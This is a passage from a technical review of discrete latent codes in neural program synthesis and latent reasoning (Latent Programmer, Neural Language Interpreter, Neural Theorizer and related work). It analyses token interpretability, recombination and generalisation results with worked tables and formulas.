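Plans can also be readable by design. SketchAdapt, a system from 2019, first writes a program with holes, such as a `GetToken` call without its arguments, and then fills the holes by trying out possibilities. A programmer can understand such a sketch at once. SketchAdapt solved 62% of tasks and the Latent Programmer 67%, in a slightly modified DSL and with similar running times. The two systems also fill in details by different methods, so the five-point gap does not measure the effect of readability alone.

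### What the tokens stood for

For the initials task, the Latent Programmer predicted the code 14 36 36 36 and wrote a correct program with eight expressions. The program extracts the number, adds a colon, then adds the first, second and last capital letters, each followed by a full stop. The transformer without a code failed on this task. The code looks like the plan a person would make, with 14 for "number and colon" and 36 for "initial and full stop".

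The three copies of token 36 correspond to three different pieces of the program. The token does not determine which initial to extract, so the decoder has to get this from the specification or from the token's position. Someone with only the latent code could not reconstruct the program. One example also cannot show whether 36 means "initial and full stop" in other programs, or something broader such as "repeat the last pattern". Hong and colleagues report that individual tokens were difficult to interpret explicitly in the full DSL.

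They therefore built a toy DSL with a single kind of expression, which extracts the part of a string between two items, such as numbers, words, alphanumeric strings or punctuation marks. The model had ten tokens, three of them reserved for padding and for marking the start and end of a code. In the published examples, each expression gets one token, so it is easy to see which token stands for which expression.

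In one of these examples, a program with the code 4 9 7 7 turns "180,5275" into "5275180,5275180180". It outputs the second number, then everything from the first number to the last, then the first number twice. This suggests that 4 stands for "last number" (here also the second), 9 for a longer span, and 7 for "first number".

Hong and colleagues then chose six common operations and counted how often the model represented each one with each token. Tokens 5 and 9 never appeared for these operations, so the table leaves them out. The bottom row shows the total for each column.

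| Operation | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 6 | Token 7 | Token 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get first number | 12% | 5% | 9% | 70% | 6% |
| Get last number | 22% | 49% | 11% | 8% | 8% |
| Get first word | 10% | 20% | 56% | 7% | 9% |
| Get last word | 75% | 4% | 6% | 9% | 6% |
| Get first alphanumeric string | 11% | 3% | 35% | 42% | 9% |
| Get last alphanumeric string | 45% | 29% | 22% | 0% | 4% |
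| Column total | 175 | 110 | 139 | 136 | 42 |

The choice of token is clearly associated with the operation. Token 7 went to 70% of the "get first number" operations, and token 3 went to 75% of the "get last word" operations. If the operations had no influence on the choice, all six rows would look alike. Hong and colleagues conclude in their slides that tokens "often have high-level semantic meaning".

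### Reading the table in the other direction

Each row starts from a known operation and gives the probability of a token. Someone who inspects a code has the opposite problem. The token is visible and the operation is unknown. Bayes' rule converts one probability into the other:

$$P(\text{operation} \mid \text{token}) = \frac{P(\text{token} \mid \text{operation}) \, P(\text{operation})}{\sum_{o} P(\text{token} \mid o) \, P(o)}$$

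If the six operations are equally common and no others occur, the probabilities $P(o)$ cancel out, and the probability of an operation given a token is its entry divided by the column total. For "get first number" given token 7, this is 70/136, or about 51%. That is lower than the 70% of "get first number" operations that receive token 7, mainly because 42% of "get first alphanumeric string" operations also receive it.

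| Token | Most likely operation | Second most likely |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Last word, 43% | Last alphanumeric string, 26% |
| 4 | Last number, 45% | Last alphanumeric string, 26% |
| 6 | First word, 40% | First alphanumeric string, 25% |
| 7 | First number, 51% | First alphanumeric string, 31% |

Token 8 is close to useless, since no operation has a probability above 21%. Across all the tokens, always guessing the most likely operation would be right about 43% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing at random. The tokens therefore provide some information about the operation, but far less than a line of DSL code does.

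The result also depends on how common each operation is. If "get first alphanumeric string" were three times as common as each of the others, token 7 would mean "first number" only 32% of the time and "first alphanumeric string" 57% of the time. The best reading of the token would change even though the model and its token choices stayed the same. A dictionary of tokens compiled on one set of programs may be wrong for another.

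Counting operations outside the table would lower the probabilities above. In another published example, the program takes the first number and then the second word, and its code is 7 3. On the input "44 j.Oz.peQy,1", the second word is "Oz", which is not the last word. Token 3, whose most likely reading is "last word", therefore also stands for an operation that the table does not include.

Some of the confusion may be harmless. In ".023 Jz", the first number and the first alphanumeric string are the same, so either operation gives the right result. Hong and colleagues suggest that the tokens capture what an expression does rather than how it is written. Token 7 matches the broader label "first number or first alphanumeric string" 82% of the time and "the first of something" 88% of the time, though half of the operations in the table fit the second label.

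A label can hold every time a token appears and still be too broad to be useful. Every expression in the toy DSL extracts part of a string, so "extract part of a string" is a reliable label for any token but doesn't distinguish one token from another. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) describes the same problem with a neuron that responds only to pictures of pets. The label "animal" is too broad, but it gets a perfect score if we check only whether the picture shows an animal whenever the neuron is active. Checking only the other direction, whether the neuron is active whenever the picture fits the label, gives a perfect score to "dog", which is too narrow. A good label for a token has to do well in both directions.

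*Codebook Features* (2023) studied language models whose internal activations pass through a codebook. For simple text patterns, it measured a code's precision, meaning how often the pattern was present when the code was active, which is what a reader needs to know to interpret the code. The codes' average precision was over 30% higher than that of the best single neuron, adjusted to catch the same share of cases. The researchers also activated codes to see whether the model's output changed as expected, which Hong and colleagues did not do for their tokens. A comparable test for the Latent Programmer would replace token 7 with token 4, keep the specification fixed, and check whether the decoder writes "last number" instead of "first number".

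### Keywords in Python code

Hong and colleagues also trained the model, with 400 tokens, on code from GitHub to write Python functions from short descriptions. They could not run many of the programs, which depended on missing libraries or needed complex objects as inputs, so they used BLEU, which measures how much a text overlaps with a reference. With a budget of 100 programs, the Latent Programmer scored 21.3 and the transformer without a code scored 17.2.

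To interpret a token, the researchers collected all the programs whose latent code contained it and ranked the words in those programs by TF-IDF, which is high for words that are frequent in one group of texts and rare elsewhere. For one token, the top words included `dirname`, `glob` and `isdir`, which concern files and folders. The top words for other tokens concerned network servers, software packages, time intervals and timeouts.

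This method starts from the token, as a reader would, but it does not show how reliable the reading is. Suppose a token appears in 1,000 programs, 50 of which deal with files. If file operations are rare elsewhere in the data, file-related words could still top the token's keyword list, even though the label "files" would be wrong for 95% of those programs. The published list contains only five tokens, selected because their keywords had something in common. Hong and colleagues say that strong clusters of meaning were hard to see across all the tokens, which they attribute to the size and noisiness of the data.

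### One token for each edit

A token that stands for a change to a program may be easier to interpret, because one can compare the program before and after the change. In *Learning to Improve Code Efficiency*, Chen, Tarlow and colleagues (2022) trained a model on about 800,000 pairs of Python programs from Google's Code Jam contest. The programs in each pair solve the same problem and have similar text, but one is at least 1.2 times as fast as the other.

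The same encoder turns the slow and the fast program into vectors, and the model subtracts one from the other. The difference represents the edit, and vector quantisation replaces it with one of 64 codebook entries. The decoder then has to write the fast program from the slow program and this entry. To use the model, one gives the decoder a new program with each of the 64 entries in turn, which produces 64 suggestions.

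Chen and colleagues found that a token often caused a single kind of change, such as adding a heap (a data structure that quickly finds the smallest item) or replacing a for-loop with a while-loop. Their method resembles the isolated-effect test because they chose the token themselves and observed the decoder's output. But they reported examples and did not measure how consistently each token had its effect. In one case, the decoder made a loop end early, as intended, but also made several unrelated changes that did not affect the program's behaviour.

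Such a count would be feasible, since 64 tokens and 100 test programs would give 6,400 edits to sort by type. However, each edit has only one token, so the code is monolithic and the recombination test does not apply.

The suggestions were also more varied and closer to known fast solutions than those of an ordinary transformer. Chen and colleagues scored each suggestion from 0 to 1 by its textual similarity to faster solutions of the same problem. The 64 suggestions averaged 0.76, compared with 0.57 for 64 random samples from the transformer. They had replaced all variable and function names with generic ones to simplify the data, so they could not run the edited programs to check whether they were correct or fast.

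In a version with a continuous code, the decoder ignored the code and produced the same suggestion every time. Here, the discrete tokens not only organised the search but also kept the decoder using the code.

*SkexGen* (Xu, Willis and colleagues, 2022) divides its latent code into types in advance. It generates construction sequences for computer-aided design, which are lists of steps such as sketching an outline and extruding it into a solid. It has separate codebooks for the topology of a sketch, its geometry and the extrusion, so a designer can keep one kind of code and vary another, and the position of a token identifies which aspect of the design it controls. *Learning to Quantize Vulnerability Patterns and Match to Locate Statement-Level Vulnerabilities* (2023) uses a codebook to recognise program code instead of writing it. It groups vulnerable statements into learned patterns, and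 a detector compares new functions with them.

### Plans and reasoning in language models

*iCLP* (Chen and Niu, 2025), the recent work most similar to the Latent Programmer, adds plan tokens to the vocabulary of a large language model. A language model breaks a worked solution into steps and summarises the plan for each step in a short English sentence. An autoencoder then compresses each sentence into six tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Chen and Niu fine-tune a model to write six plan tokens before each step of its reasoning.

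They also fine-tuned models with the plans left in English, which allows a direct comparison between readable and unreadable plans. The figures below are for a seven-billion-parameter model. They trained it on CodeContests, a set of competition problems, and also tested it on two standard Python programming benchmarks.

| Training | CodeContests | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 53.0% | 74.9% |
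| Plans in English | 19.4% | 56.5% | 75.6% |
| Plans as tokens | 26.7% | 66.5% | 86.9% |

Token plans solved 44 of the 165 CodeContests problems, and English plans solved 32. Chen and Niu argue that written plans are too specific to one question and pass on errors in their wording. They base their case for interpretability on the reasoning that the model still writes in English after each plan, not on the tokens. In their t-SNE plots, plans for the same category of mathematics question form clusters. But each point is an average over a plan's six tokens, so the plots give no information about any single token.

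*Token Assorted* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compresses a language model's reasoning. An autoencoder replaces each stretch of 16 text tokens with one of 1,024 latent tokens, and the model learns to write the beginning of its reasoning in latent tokens and the rest in words. Across seven mathematics benchmarks, an eight-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 37.9%, compared with 33.4% for one that reasoned entirely in words. Replacing all of the words with latent tokens reduced the average to 15.0%. Su and colleagues think the remaining text helps the model interpret the latent tokens.

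They acknowledge that opaque tokens may raise safety concerns, and respond that their decoder can translate the tokens back into text. But the decoder also receives the question, so, as with the Latent Programmer, part of the text may come from that input rather than from the tokens.

The language model in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) solves arithmetic problems with about six latent tokens in place of roughly 120 tokens of text. A separate decoder, which sees only the latent tokens, turns them into sentences. In one problem, a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the task is to find his weekly total in metres. The decoded reasoning gives the correct number, 540, but in miles, and has him running 180 miles "in a sprint". The decoded reasoning for another problem changes a woman's name from Eliza to Ethan.

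Such errors are a serious problem for a reader, although Chang and colleagues consider them inconsequential because the calculation is right. The decoder writes fluent sentences whether or not the tokens contain the details, so a reader can't tell from the text what the model represented and what the decoder made up. The Latent Programmer's decoder can also invent details, but its output is a program, and running it on the examples will often expose a mistake.

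In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) add reserved tokens with random initial vectors to a language model and train it to write a short sequence of them before its answer. Early in training, these tokens have access to a written chain of reasoning that the answer cannot access directly, so any useful information from the reasoning has to reach the answer through the tokens. No training loss requires the written reasoning to be recoverable from the tokens. The model used up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens with comparable performance.

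A few of the reserved tokens became very common and most stayed rare, much like words in a natural language. Ramji and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learned meaningful concepts and reuses them. But we cannot tell what a token does from its frequency, and without a reference text there is no table like the one for the toy DSL to start from.

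## Tokens that are executed one step at a time

The Neural Language Interpreter (NLI) also learns its tokens without a reference text, but running a token can show what it does. Macfarlane and colleagues train the model on input-output examples alone and, as in the Latent Program Network (LPN), leave out the pair to be predicted. The Latent Programmer's decoder can consult the specification, but NLI's executor receives only the code and a new input, so the code must contain everything that distinguishes one program from another.

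### From examples to a sequence of tokens

The encoder is a small transformer that processes each input-output pair separately. For pair $i$ it returns one vector $e_t^{(i)}$ for each position $t$ in the program. There are ten positions in the list-shifting tasks and four in the other tasks. NLI averages the vectors over the pairs in the specification $S$, as the LPN does, but separately at each position:

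$$\bar{e}_t = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i} e_t^{(i)}$$

A small feed-forward network turns each average into 512 logits, one per vocabulary token, and Gumbel-Softmax turns the logits into weights $z_t$. The latent program is the sequence $z_1, \ldots, z_T$.

One of the 512 entries is a skip token, which leaves the list unchanged. All programs have the same number of positions, and programs that need fewer steps fill the rest with skips. Printed codes omit the skips, so 231 231 stands for a ten-position program with eight skips.

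### Running the program

The executor is a two-layer transformer $d$ that runs once for each position, with the same weights every time. Step $t$ has three parts:

$$\tilde{\pi}_t = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{d(s_{t-1},\, E_v^\top z_t) + h_t}{\tau}\right)$$

$$\pi_t = z_{t,\text{skip}}\, \pi_{t-1} + (1 - z_{t,\text{skip}})\, \tilde{\pi}_t$$

$$s_t = E_{io}^\top \pi_t$$

In the first line, the transformer combines the current list $s_{t-1}$ with the token's codebook vector $E_v^\top z_t$ to propose a new list, $\tilde{\pi}_t$, which gives a probability for every possible element at each position. As in the encoder, $h_t$ is Gumbel noise and $\tau$ is a temperature.

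The second line applies the skip. If the skip token has a weight of 0.9, the first element was 4 and the proposal is 6, the result gives 4 a probability of 0.9 and 6 a probability of 0.1. A skip weight of 1 keeps the old list exactly. The third line turns the probabilities back into vectors, using the same table $E_{io}$ that embedded the original input.

If 231 shifts a list left by one, the code 231 231 turns 4 6 7 1 9 0 3 8 5 2 into 6 7 1 9 0 3 8 5 2 4 at the first step and 7 1 9 0 3 8 5 2 4 6 at the second. The eight skips that follow leave the list unchanged.

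The third line matters most for recombination. Each step receives a list in the same form as an ordinary input, so a token that has learned to reverse inputs can also reverse another token's output. The executor has no other memory between steps. Baek and colleagues add a training loss to keep their model's intermediate states close to valid observations, whereas NLI's architecture forces each intermediate state through a list. That list can still be a blend of several lists, for the reasons given earlier for soft codes.

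### A small penalty for using more tokens

Nothing so far stops the model from giving every training program its own token. Shifts of one to five places would then use five different tokens, and the executor would get no practice in applying one token to the result of another. Macfarlane and colleagues therefore add a penalty that approximates the number of different tokens in a training batch:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \sum_{k} \Big[ 1 - \prod_{b,\,i} \big(1 - p_{b,i,k}\big) \Big]$$

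Here $p_{b,i,k}$ is the probability of token $k$ at position $i$ of program $b$. The product is the probability that token $k$ appears nowhere in the batch, if all positions are independent. A token with a 1% probability at each of 500 positions counts as almost certainly used, since $1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 0.993$. To avoid the penalty, the encoder has to bring a token's probability close to zero at every position in the batch.

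This formula, from the paper's appendix, counts a repeated token only once. The version in the main text counts a token at every position where it appears, so three copies of 231 count three times.

A language with a single token would minimise the penalty, so the penalty needs a small weight. Its weight is 0.00001, so even using all 512 tokens adds only about 0.005 to the loss. That can still matter once the model predicts the training outputs almost perfectly, because the penalty then determines which of several equally good codes has the lowest loss.

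The penalty favours a small vocabulary but not short programs. Baek and colleagues penalise length instead. For each example, their training multiplies the error by a factor that grows with each step, then selects the number of steps that gives the lowest result.

### Search from many starting points

The encoder's output is a first guess, which NLI refines by gradient search, as the LPN does. The search adjusts the position vectors $e = (e_1, \ldots, e_T)$ from which the encoder's last layer computes the tokens:

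$$e^* = \arg\max_{e} \; \mathbb{E}_{g,h} \Big[ \sum_{j} \log p_\theta\big(y_j \mid x_j,\, z(e, g),\, h\big) \Big]$$

The expectation is over the Gumbel noise in the encoder ($g$) and in the executor ($h$), so a program that works for only one draw scores badly. The temperatures fall during the search, as they do in training.

For the shift tasks, the search starts from 1,024 random points around the encoder's guess and takes 100 gradient steps from each, or 102,400 steps per task. The task with composed primitives uses 8,192 starting points, for 819,200 steps. Accuracy on that task rose with the number of both starts and steps. Macfarlane and colleagues identify the computation this search requires as the main bottleneck. The number of steps is still tiny compared with the number of possible codes, which is about $10^{27}$ for 512 tokens in ten positions.

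### Shifts made of ones and twos

The paper prints six codes from a model trained on shifts of one to five places:

| Shift | Code | Sum if 231 = 1 and 476 = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 231 | 1 |
| 2 | 231 231 | 1 + 1 |
| 3 | 231 231 231 | 1 + 1 + 1 |
| 4 | 231 476 231 | 1 + 2 + 1 |
| 5 | 231 476 476 | 1 + 2 + 2 |
| 8 (not in training) | 231 231 231 231 476 476 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 |

The sums are all correct. The first row determines the value of token 231 and the fourth determines the value of token 476, so the other four rows serve as checks. The last row is the most informative check because the search had to find a sequence longer than any of the printed training codes. Each step receives one token and no number, so the code cannot store "shift" with the argument 8.

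Macfarlane and colleagues write that the model "consistently" represents a two-step shift with token 476, but the code for a shift of two is 231 231. Every printed code begins with 231, so the codes would look the same if 476 shifted by two only after a 231 and did something else at the start of a program.

### Thirty-four codes for one shift

If the two tokens do have these meanings, there are many other ways to write a shift of eight. Any sequence of ones and twos that adds up to eight will do:

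| Copies of 476 | Copies of 231 | Length | Orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 15 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| **Total** | | | **34** |

The printed code is one of the 15 in the third row. A code for eight is either a code for seven followed by a one or a code for six followed by a two, so each total is the sum of the previous two, and the totals grow quickly: 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34. If skips can go anywhere among the ten positions, a shift of eight has 6,765 full codes.

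The printed code and 476 476 476 476 have different lengths and first tokens, but they should do exactly the same thing. The codes 231 231 and 231 476 should do different things, although they differ in only one token. Counting different codes can therefore overstate the number of different programs, and two searches that return different codes may have found the same program.

For shifts, one can add up the values and compare the totals, because the order of shifts makes no difference. Order does matter for most operations. For example, shifting 1 2 3 4 5 left by one place and then reversing it gives 1 5 4 3 2, while reversing first gives 4 3 2 1 5. The general solution is to run both codes on many inputs and compare the outputs. Comparing codes from separately trained models requires this anyway, because 231 may not be a shift in another model, and that model may not divide shifts into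 ones and twos.

Written programs have a related problem, which *Leveraging Grammar and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis* (2018) calls program aliasing. Many programs can fit the same few examples, but training on one reference program treats the others as wrong. NLI's training compares outputs, so it doesn't penalise equivalent codes, but it also does little to make the model use one of them consistently.

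Capone (2026), in *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward*, measured how much codes for the same rule vary in a different model. One network receives worked examples of a rule for transforming coloured grids and produces a code of eight symbols from an alphabet of 32. An executor then applies the rule to a new grid, using only that code. Across 239 families of rules from ARC-AGI-1, looking up an identical code from earlier examples identified the right family 22% of the time, while choosing the earlier code with the fewest differing symbols did so 42% of the time. Codes for the same rule were therefore often similar but not identical. Similarity would be less useful for identifying shifts from the shift codes above, because changing one token gives a different shift.

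### Accuracy on unfamiliar programs

Macfarlane and colleagues built three test suites with lists of 20 elements. In *Longer shifts*, training uses shifts of one to five places and testing uses shifts of six to ten. In *Shorter shifts*, training uses shifts of seven to nine places and testing uses shifts of one to three. In *Composed primitives*, training uses more than 20 single operations, such as reversing a list or adding two to every element, and testing uses combinations of two or more. The table gives accuracy on the unfamiliar programs, averaged over three training runs.

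| Method | Longer shifts | Shorter shifts | Composed primitives |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Test-time training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| LPN | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| LPN with search | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Discrete LPN | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Discrete LPN with search | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| NLI | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| NLI, sampling from the encoder | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
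| NLI with gradient search | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

In-context learning here means a transformer that receives the examples together with the new input and has no separate code. Every method scored at least 0.95 on familiar programs, so the differences come from generalisation. Macfarlane and colleagues also gave the other methods deeper decoders to match the amount of computation NLI uses, but this lowered their accuracy on familiar programs and did not help them generalise.

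NLI's encoder is no better at unfamiliar programs than the other models. It was trained to produce codes for short shifts and gives a wrong code for a shift of eight. The executor and its vocabulary do generalise, since the executor can run the right code once the search supplies it.

The codes for longer shifts may not be hard to find. If each of the ten positions holds 231, 476 or a skip, there are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ possible codes. If the tokens mean what they appear to mean, 11% of these codes shift by eight, and the share ranges from 5% for a shift of six to 15% for a shift of ten. A simple search restricted to these three tokens should therefore succeed quickly, and could replace 102,400 gradient steps. Sampling from the encoder reached only 0.10, perhaps because the encoder assigns too much probability to skips at most positions.

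The perfect score on shorter shifts needs more care. Macfarlane and colleagues describe it as "decompiling" long shifts into primitives. But these shifts wrap around, so shifting a list of 20 elements by 21 places is the same as shifting it by one. A model with a separate token for each training shift could solve every test task this way:

$$7 + 7 + 7 = 21 \to 1, \qquad 7 + 7 + 8 = 22 \to 2, \qquad 7 + 8 + 8 = 23 \to 3$$

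Such a model would recombine its tokens correctly, but it would not have found a smaller primitive inside the long shifts. The code for a shift of one would show whether the paper's model found one, since it would contain either one token or at least three, but the paper prints codes only for the suite with longer shifts.

The suite of composed primitives is the most demanding, because the model has to combine different operations whose order often matters. Some of its test programs may still be easy because they are equivalent to a single operation in the library, as adding one twice is equivalent to adding two. This could explain why every method solves at least 13% of the tasks without having learned to compose anything. Capone checked for such overlaps in the grid tasks and found that only 6 of 212 held-out pairs of operations did something new. Training had already covered the rest in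 some form, partly because it included rotated, reflected and recoloured versions of each task. Such overlap cannot explain NLI's rise from 0.17 to 0.91, because the other methods had the same test.

### Tokens without steps

The discrete LPN separates the effect of using tokens from the effect of executing them step by step. Its encoder produces a sequence of tokens with Gumbel-Softmax. The executor receives the whole sequence, prepended to the input list, and produces the output in one pass. The tokens could in principle be recombined, but the model has no mechanism for applying one token to the result of another.

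With or without search, it reached at most 0.02, 0.00 and 0.20 on the three suites. The continuous LPN did about as well on shifts, and better on composed primitives when both used search (0.29 against 0.20). Replacing the vector with tokens therefore did not produce generalisation by itself. For a single-pass executor, a new sequence of six tokens is as novel an input as a new vector, even if each token appeared many times in training.

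The comparison with NLI is not perfectly controlled. The discrete LPN is wider, with 512 dimensions per vector instead of 128, and its published settings do not include a token-reuse penalty. Removing parts of NLI one at a time gives a closer comparison:

| Part removed | Accuracy on unfamiliar programs |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Discrete code | 1% |
| Recurrent execution | 2% |
| Discrete intermediate results | 5% |
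| Gumbel noise in the executor | 5% |
| Skip token | 24% |
| Token-reuse penalty | 66% |
| Gumbel noise in the encoder | 76% |

The 97% matches the average of 0.99, 1.00 and 0.91, so these figures appear to be averages over the three suites. Stepwise execution and a discrete code each fail without the other. NLI also needs the results between steps to be discrete.

A likely reason is that errors accumulate. If each step left 5% of an element's probability in the wrong place and nothing corrected it, only about 74% would be in the right place after six steps. Pushing each intermediate result towards a definite list removes small errors before the next step. It also keeps the result similar to the inputs the executor was trained on.

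Removing the noise from the encoder is a much milder change than removing the discrete code. Without noise, the encoder still has to express its program as weights over 512 tokens, and it can learn to put nearly all the weight on one of them. The noise encourages this because a token needs a large lead to be chosen reliably. When one of two competing tokens has a logit only 1 higher, the noise reverses their order 27% of the time. With a lead of 5, this happens 0.7% of the time. In the executor, removing the noise was about as damaging as removing the discrete results altogether.

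The paper describes the effect of removing the token-reuse penalty as a "small drop", but its figure shows accuracy falling from 97% to 66%. It also says that the penalty matters for shorter shifts and has no effect on longer ones. This is consistent with the figure if accuracy fell to roughly 8% on shorter shifts and stayed about the same on the other suites. That would be some evidence against the wrap-around explanation above, because without the penalty the model would be free to use a separate token for each training shift, yet it could no longer solve the task.

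The lowest scores may exaggerate how much recombination depends on each part of the model. The complete model averages 6% even without search, because it solves 17% of the composed primitives at the first attempt. A variant that scores 1% with search is therefore failing at tasks that don't require search. It may not have learned the training programs properly, as happened when the temperature fell too fast. The figure does not give accuracy on familiar programs, which would show whether a variant cannot recombine its tokens or never learned useful ones.

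### Steps without separate meanings

Capone's executor also updates its state once per symbol, but the symbols do not behave like steps in a program. Capone compared codes for single operations with codes for pairs of operations. When training used gradients from the executor, as in NLI, the code for a pair contained the usual code for one of its operations in only 2% of cases, compared with about 1% by chance. Capone also tried to decode the executor's state after each symbol, to see whether it matched the grid produced by the first operation of a two-operation rule, and found no evidence that the executor applied the operations in order.

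Discrete symbols did not improve results on new combinations either. When Capone separately trained the part that processes the example grids, the model solved 72.3% of single operations with symbols and 63.8% with real-valued vectors. But it solved only 19.1% of new three-step transformations with symbols and 19.2% with vectors. When Capone trained everything together through the symbols, the model solved only 7.7% of the new transformations.

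The design of the executor may explain the contrast with NLI. Capone's executor keeps a hidden state from one symbol to the next and produces a grid only at the end, so its intermediate states do not have to be grids. All eight positions contain a symbol even when the rule is a single operation, so the model can spread one operation over several symbols. Capone's model also does no search at test time, and the tasks are different, so the comparison cannot isolate one cause, but it shows that processing symbols in order is not enough to give each symbol its own meaning.

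### What the printed codes establish

NLI's shift codes look more like a program than anything in the LPN, and the executor makes them easy to test. But the published evidence is six codes from one toy task, apparently from a single trained model. Shifting is also an unusually favourable case, because one number fully describes a program and any two tokens can be swapped without changing the result.

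There is no count of how often each NLI token accompanies each operation, which would be evidence of association, although the test set contains 10,000 tasks whose true programs are known. A table of these counts for NLI's composed primitives, like the one for the Latent Programmer's toy DSL, would show whether "reverse" has one token, has several, or shares one with another operation.

The code for a shift of one is direct evidence of token 231's isolated effect, since the model solves these tasks almost perfectly, but there is no such evidence for token 476. Only one printed code for an unfamiliar shift is available as evidence of recombination. The 0.99 accuracy shows that the search nearly always finds a code that works, but not that the code's tokens add up to the right number. Those results also come from soft codes, so a printed sequence may omit part of what the executor received.

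Capone tested the code more systematically. When the executor was given a code from another task, it got only 1% of grids completely right, which confirms that it relied on the code. Replacing one symbol at a time showed that the first two positions had most of the effect. A newly trained executor could also learn the code from the first network's messages. It solved 15% of the new three-step transformations, compared with 0.4% when the messages were shuffled between tasks.

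The shift model could be tested exhaustively, because only 2,046 sequences of one to ten tokens can be made from 231 and 476. One could run each sequence as a hard code, with skips in the remaining positions, and compare the result with the shift predicted by adding ones and twos. This would test 476 alone, both tokens in every order, and all 34 codes for a shift of eight, and it would take fewer runs of the executor than the search needs for a single task.

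## Whether a code holds the program or the answer

The Neural Language Interpreter learns from groups of examples that share a program. The Neural Theorizer (Baek et al., ICML 2026) learns from single pairs of pictures, one from before a change and one from after it. Nothing in the training data shows which pairs share a program. A code inferred from a single pair can store the output instead of the program.

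### From two pictures to a program

GridWorld is the simplest of the three domains Baek and colleagues tested. A picture is a 10 × 10 grid with one object, and a program is a sequence of moves that each shift the object one cell up, down, left or right. Suppose the object starts in row 2, column 3 and ends in row 3, column 5.

A pretrained encoder $E$ turns each grid into a vector of 32 numbers, called a state, and a matching decoder $D$ turns states back into grids. Two other networks then take turns. The selector $q$, which the paper calls the "theory programmer", receives the current state and the state of the target grid, and picks one token by vector quantisation. The executor $f$ applies this token and returns the next state:

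$$s_1 = E(x), \qquad z_k = q\big(s_k, E(y)\big), \qquad s_{k+1} = f(s_k, z_k)$$

In the example, the model could pick a token for "down" and then a token for "right" twice. The selector receives the result of each step before it picks the next token, whereas the Neural Language Interpreter's encoder produces a whole program at once.

The decoder also turns the state after every step into a grid $\hat{y}_k$, which the model compares with the target $y$. During training, it picks the program length with the lowest weighted error,

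$$k^* = \arg\min_k \; \lambda^k \, \ell(y, \hat{y}_k),$$

and learns only from the error at that step. If $\lambda$ is greater than 1, longer programs need a lower error to win. The paper describes $\lambda$ this way, but its published settings for GridWorld are 0.95 and 1.00. At 0.95, an extra step wins unless it raises the error by more than about 5%, so training slightly favours longer programs, up to a limit of four steps. The preference for short programs in GridWorld comes from test time, when the model stops at the first grid that is close enough to the target.

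### Keeping the intermediate states valid

So far, a state in the middle of a program does not have to correspond to any grid. The state after "down" could be an arbitrary vector, as long as the next two steps turn it into the right final state. A token learned this way might only work after one particular other token. Baek and colleagues therefore add a state-grounding loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{state}} = \sum_k \big\lVert s_k - \mathrm{sg}[E(D(s_k))] \big\rVert^2$$

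The decoder turns the state into a grid, and the encoder turns that grid back into a state. If the state corresponds to a real grid, this round trip changes almost nothing. If the state decodes to a blurred grid, or carries information that the grid does not show, the re-encoded state differs from the original, and the loss pulls the original towards it.

When Baek and colleagues removed this loss, training collapsed. The share of outputs the model reproduced for familiar programs fell from 91.4% to zero, and every other accuracy score also fell to zero. The loss is therefore necessary for training this model, but the test can't show whether it also makes tokens reusable, because a model that reproduces nothing has no useful tokens to examine. Capone's model is better evidence on reusability, since it learned to solve many tasks without such a constraint, but its symbols had no separate meanings.

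### Explaining an example and transferring to another

Baek and colleagues infer each code from one pair, $(x^{(1)}, y^{(1)})$, and score it twice. For the *self-explanation* score, they run the code on the same input, $x^{(1)}$. For the *transfer* score, they run it on a new input, $x^{(2)}$, and compare the result with the true program's output.

Two codes for the example above show why both scores are necessary. One stores the move, and the other stores the cell where the object ended up:

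| | Start | Correct end | Code: "one down, two right" | Code: "row 3, column 5" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own example | Row 2, column 3 | Row 3, column 5 | Row 3, column 5 | Row 3, column 5 |
| New input | Row 7, column 1 | Row 8, column 3 | Row 8, column 3 | Row 3, column 5 |

Both codes explain their own example perfectly. The second fails on every new starting cell, because the same move takes different cells to different places. On their project page, Baek and colleagues call the gap between the two scores the main failure to watch for.

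Baek and colleagues compared the Neural Theorizer with two monolithic codes, a continuous vector trained as a variational autoencoder and a single token. The executor runs only once with either code. They also tried gradient search on the continuous code, in the style of the Latent Program Network (LPN). For the Neural Theorizer, they tried a search that samples 64 programs, discards those that fail on the given pair, and keeps the most common of the rest.

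The hardest GridWorld setting nominally uses a third of the short programs for training, but training always includes the four triple moves, such as three steps up, plus about a third of the rest. This leaves 11 training programs and 13 held-out ones. The only single step among the 11 is "up". The longer test programs have four to eight steps. Each cell in the table gives self-explanation, then transfer, averaged over three training runs.

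| Code | Familiar programs | New combinations | Longer programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous vector | 0.975 / 0.001 | 0.431 / 0.000 | 0.053 / 0.000 |
| Continuous vector with search | 0.994 / 0.000 | 0.726 / 0.000 | 0.209 / 0.000 |
| Single token | 0.988 / 0.983 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
| Token sequence | 0.914 / 0.911 | 0.934 / 0.933 | 0.853 / 0.845 |
| Token sequence with search | 0.993 / 0.970 | 0.995 / 0.976 | 0.978 / 0.907 |

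The continuous code almost never transfers, even for programs included in training. Search improves only how well it explains its own example, because the search fits only that example. With two thirds of the programs in training, its self-explanation on new combinations rose to 0.929, close to the token sequence's 0.964, but its transfer remained at zero. Measuring only self-explanation would therefore have suggested that both codes generalise.

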